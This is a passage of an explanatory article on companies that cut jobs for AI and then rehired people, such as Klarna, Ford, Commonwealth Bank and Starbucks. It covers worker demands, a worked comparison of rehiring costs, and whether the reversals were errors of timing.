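If Gartner is right, many of the jobs that come back will have new titles. Sometimes the work will have changed too. Brooks Holtom, the Georgetown management professor, suggested to Bussewitz that a returning retail worker could audit a chatbot's conversations with customers and recommend improvements. If that worker spends half the week auditing and half answering customers, only half of their time goes to the work they did before.

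A new title can also hide that a job is unchanged. It lets the company avoid advertising a post it said it no longer needed, and reset the pay.

### Specialists, offshore staff and veterans

Klarna began its return to human support with a tiny pilot of freelancers who chose their own hours. Hong reported, citing a company spokesperson, that by November 2026 Klarna had begun directly hiring a "small number" of highly skilled people for "complex, sensitive cases" and wanted them to find out where human contact helps customers most. It is unclear whether these hires replaced the freelance scheme or grew out of it.

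Forrester forecasts that many jobs will return either offshore or at lower wages. TNW points out that the worker then suffers for the employer's mistake. Suppose a company automates a $60,000 job, finds that the software can't do it, and hires someone abroad for $35,000. The company still saves $25,000 a year, so its accounts may show the failed project as a success.

In Europe, large multinationals will soon face stricter rules on consulting staff before such decisions. TNW reports that member states have until 1 January 2028 to put into national law a revised directive on European works councils, the bodies through which these companies consult employees across borders. Companies will have to consult staff early enough for a thorough assessment, though the directive doesn't give staff a veto. Fines will take a company's turnover into account.

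Ford paid for experience instead, and its veterans pass some of it on to younger engineers and the AI tools. People in this position have the most bargaining power on the day they return, because the company needs them less once the tools and their juniors have absorbed their knowledge. Ford's veterans also review new designs every week, and the need for that work doesn't shrink in the same way.

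The typical returning worker may be much younger than Ford's veterans. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that in the survey by the employment-test firm SHL, 24% of workers aged 18 to 24 said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back, compared with 16% of all respondents. SHL's figures probably overstate actual job losses, but the age pattern is plausible because companies often target entry-level jobs. Almost a third of the human resources leaders in Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) said those jobs were the worst affected.

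### What workers want before they return

SHL also asked about the terms on which people would go back:

| Condition or answer | Share |
|---|---|
| A substantial pay increase | 51% |
| Guarantees about future job security | 42% |
| Openness about how the employer will use AI in the role | 40% |
| Would not return under any circumstances | 8% |

Hong's percentages for the three conditions cover only the workers whose employers had asked them back, about 325 people, so each could be off by around five percentage points. They add up to more than 100% because people could name several conditions. Among the Americans, 30% also wanted an apology or acknowledgement from the company's leaders, and 6.6% would refuse to return, according to CNBC figures cited in SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding*.

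The 8% figure probably makes workers look more forgiving than they are. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that many people don't want to return to a company that laid them off. Someone with rent to pay may dislike the idea but not rule it out. SHL also surveyed only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had turned down an offer and was still looking for work.

The survey doesn't show how many employers met these demands. An accounts clerk who is the only person who knows how each supplier bills can probably get a rise, but a call-centre worker whom the company could replace within a month probably can't.

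The demands for security and openness make sense from workers who lost their jobs because an employer predicted that AI could do them. Holtom advises returning workers to seek a one-year renewable contract with a buyout clause, which requires the employer to pay if it ends the job early. This protects the worker's income for a year but does little after that. It also gives the employer a reason to test the software properly before trying to automate the job again.

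Returning workers may also be quicker to leave. *AI Rebounding* cites a 1994 study by Sandra Robinson and Denise Rousseau, who surveyed 128 management graduates when they were recruited and again two years later. About 55% said their employer had broken obligations they thought it had accepted, and those people trusted it less and were more inclined to quit. The graduates had not been laid off and asked back, so the study is only indirect evidence, but being replaced by software that then fails seems at least as serious a breach.

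### What rehiring costs

Careerminds provides the main survey evidence on cost. It asked HR leaders whether bringing jobs back had cost more than cutting them had saved:

- 30.9% said it had cost more.
- 42.4% said they had broken even.
- 26.7% said they had still come out ahead.

Careerminds wrongly claims in a heading that 75% of organisations found the redundancies "cost more than they saved". By its own figures, that 75% includes organisations that broke even. None of the three possible answers fits companies that had rehired nobody, so Careerminds either left them out or had them guess. The answers are HR leaders' judgements and include no amounts of money. Careerminds also sells services to companies that are laying people off.

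Even so, it is plausible that so few came out ahead, because many of these companies reversed quickly. Suppose a company dismisses someone on $60,000 a year, pays two months' wages as severance, and later spends $15,000 on recruiting and training a replacement:

| | Job refilled after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | $15,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Severance | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
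| Recruiting and training | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Net saving | −$10,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Time before a 10% pay rise uses it up | Already lost | 10 months | 5 years 10 months |

In this example, a company that refills the job within three months loses money even if it pays the old wage. About half of the HR leaders said their organisation had rehired within six months. Waiting longer looks better only because the table leaves out the cost of the software and of the work that nobody did properly in the meantime, so a company that notices its mistake early should still correct it promptly.

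The original employee may be worth a higher wage. If rehiring that person avoids $10,000 of the recruiting and training costs, the company can pay 10% more for 20 months before a new hire at the old wage would have been cheaper. But the company may struggle to identify whom to rehire. Nita Chhinzer, who teaches management at the University of Guelph, told Canadian HR Reporter in *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026) that managers routinely inflate performance reviews, so employers often don't know who their key people are.

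Rehiring costs don't include everything a company loses. In Careerminds' survey, 32.9% of respondents said they had lost critical skills with the people they laid off, and 28.1% said the remaining staff couldn't fill the gap. If those people have retired or found other jobs, the company may refill their posts without recovering their knowledge.

Gartner and Forrester disagree about what rehiring will cost. Gartner forecasts that it will often cost significantly more, because the labour force is growing slowly or shrinking and companies will compete for the same people. Forrester's forecast of offshore jobs and lower wages assumes that employers have more bargaining power than workers. Both could be right about different jobs, since experienced engineers are scarce but companies can find customer service staff in many countries. Neither forecast is evidence of what employers have paid.

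Moving people to other work would have avoided some of these costs. About half of the HR leaders thought their organisation could have moved up to a quarter of those it laid off into other roles, and another 28% put the share at 26% to 50%. Yet 55% said their companies had never formally discussed doing so. Commonwealth Bank has since built a career platform that shows employees which other jobs their skills would suit, and more than 34,000 of them use it, according to Neely. The platform also shows them which of their own tasks AI might take over, which may be why the bank's chief executive calls staff nervousness understandable.

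### What happened to the AI systems?

Most of the companies that kept their AI, including Commonwealth Bank, Meta and Ford, have since expanded or improved it. In November 2026 Klarna opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that finds and buys products for customers through WhatsApp and iMessage (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). The assistant is separate from Klarna's customer service chatbot, so it isn't evidence that the chatbot improved.

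Automation therefore usually stays in place after a reversal, and most of these companies reversed only part of their decision about staffing. That fits Careerminds' finding that automation had successfully replaced at least some of the roles at 87.5% of organisations, although only 21.4% reported that it had replaced all of them without problems. A company can rehire for a third of the jobs it cut and still employ far fewer people than before.

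Starbucks went furthest in handing work back to people, returning to counting stock by hand in May 2026. It is too early to tell whether it will try automating the count again with better software.

### Are reversals just errors of timing?

One view is that these companies automated the right work too soon. Emily Potosky, a Gartner analyst, said in February 2026 that relying solely on AI "right now is premature". Chhinzer blames technology companies for predicting that businesses would adopt AI faster than they did, and vendors for promising production increases of 20% to 30%. If this view is right, a company that reversed in 2025 could succeed with the same plan a few years later.

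Others think that some work will stay with people. Bill Driscoll of the staffing firm Robert Half told Bussewitz that critical thinking, collaboration, creativity and institutional knowledge are "things that AI just can't replicate". That claim is too sweeping, because the AI assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied passed on some of the best support agents' know-how to beginners in 2020, using a model that is now very old.

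Helen Poitevin, another Gartner analyst, forecasts that businesses run largely by AI will create more jobs than they remove by 2028 or 2029, through new kinds of work "that AI cannot absorb", according to Gartner. Even if she is right, today's reversals may not last. For example, a call centre could close in 2028 because AI had taken over its refund calls, even if total employment rose because companies hired more people to design refund systems.

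The causes of the known reversals give a better test, because better models would remove some of them and leave others:

| Company | Apparent cause of the reversal | Would a better model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starbucks | The app confused similar milks and missed items | Yes, if it read images reliably |
| Klarna | Cost had counted for too much; weak answers to hard questions | Partly |
| Commonwealth Bank | The staffing assessment did not consider everything relevant | No |
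| Ford | The tools lacked experienced engineers' knowledge | Only if the engineers were there to supply it |
| Meta's Project OT | Unknown; agents progressed slowly and staff were angry | It would help with the agents, but perhaps anger staff more |

AI has improved most at carrying out tasks, as its rapid gains on tests of bank support and office workflows show. A company that rolled back automation because its software mishandled ordinary requests has good reason to test a new model.

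AI models are still weak at reading images, so Starbucks' problem may not be solved. Better models also do little to make up for missing know-how or to satisfy customers who want someone to be accountable. Improving the voice bot would not improve forecasts of next month's calls, because it was never meant to make them.

Robert Half's survey points to a similar mixture. Among managers whose organisations had restored jobs, 38% said the work needed more human oversight and quality control than expected, a need that better models should reduce. But 39% cited relationship management, which better models may not replace.

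Klarna is one of the few companies with evidence of what happened as models improved. Its chatbot handled the same share of chats in May 2025 as in February 2024, although language models improved a great deal in those 15 months. If model quality had been the main obstacle, the share should have risen. Klarna may not have upgraded the chatbot much, or it may have chosen to keep sending the same kinds of cases to people. Both explanations suggest that better models don't automatically lead to more automation.

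The timing view is therefore strongest for narrow tasks with clear right answers, and weakest where the company misjudged its own needs or where customers want someone accountable. Newer models will probably let companies manage with fewer people than they needed after a reversal. Klarna could help test this by publishing its chatbot's share of chats for 2026 by type of question, and Commonwealth Bank by publishing how many people now work on the phone line it restaffed.

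### Employers are still cutting jobs

Other companies have kept cutting jobs despite reports of reversals. Bussewitz named Microsoft, Barclays and the American supermarket chain Kroger among the latest to announce AI-related job cuts at the end of October 2026. Citing Challenger, Gray & Christmas, Hong reported that US employers had by then attributed 121,401 announced cuts to AI, more than double the 54,836 in all of 2025. Executives who read about Klarna and Ford may have concluded that those companies moved too early and that their own timing was better. Some may be using AI to explain cuts they would have made anyway.

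Other employers are reducing staff more cautiously. In a survey of customer service leaders, Gartner found that 63% were shrinking their front-line teams by not replacing people who left, while giving the remaining agents more valuable work.

National Australia Bank, one of Commonwealth Bank's main competitors, is cutting 2,500 staff and plans to lay off most of them before Christmas, according to Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026). "Technological change" is a vague reason that doesn't establish that an AI system can already do their work. If it can't, the bank will have to find replacements in 2027, after many of the people who know the work have taken other jobs.
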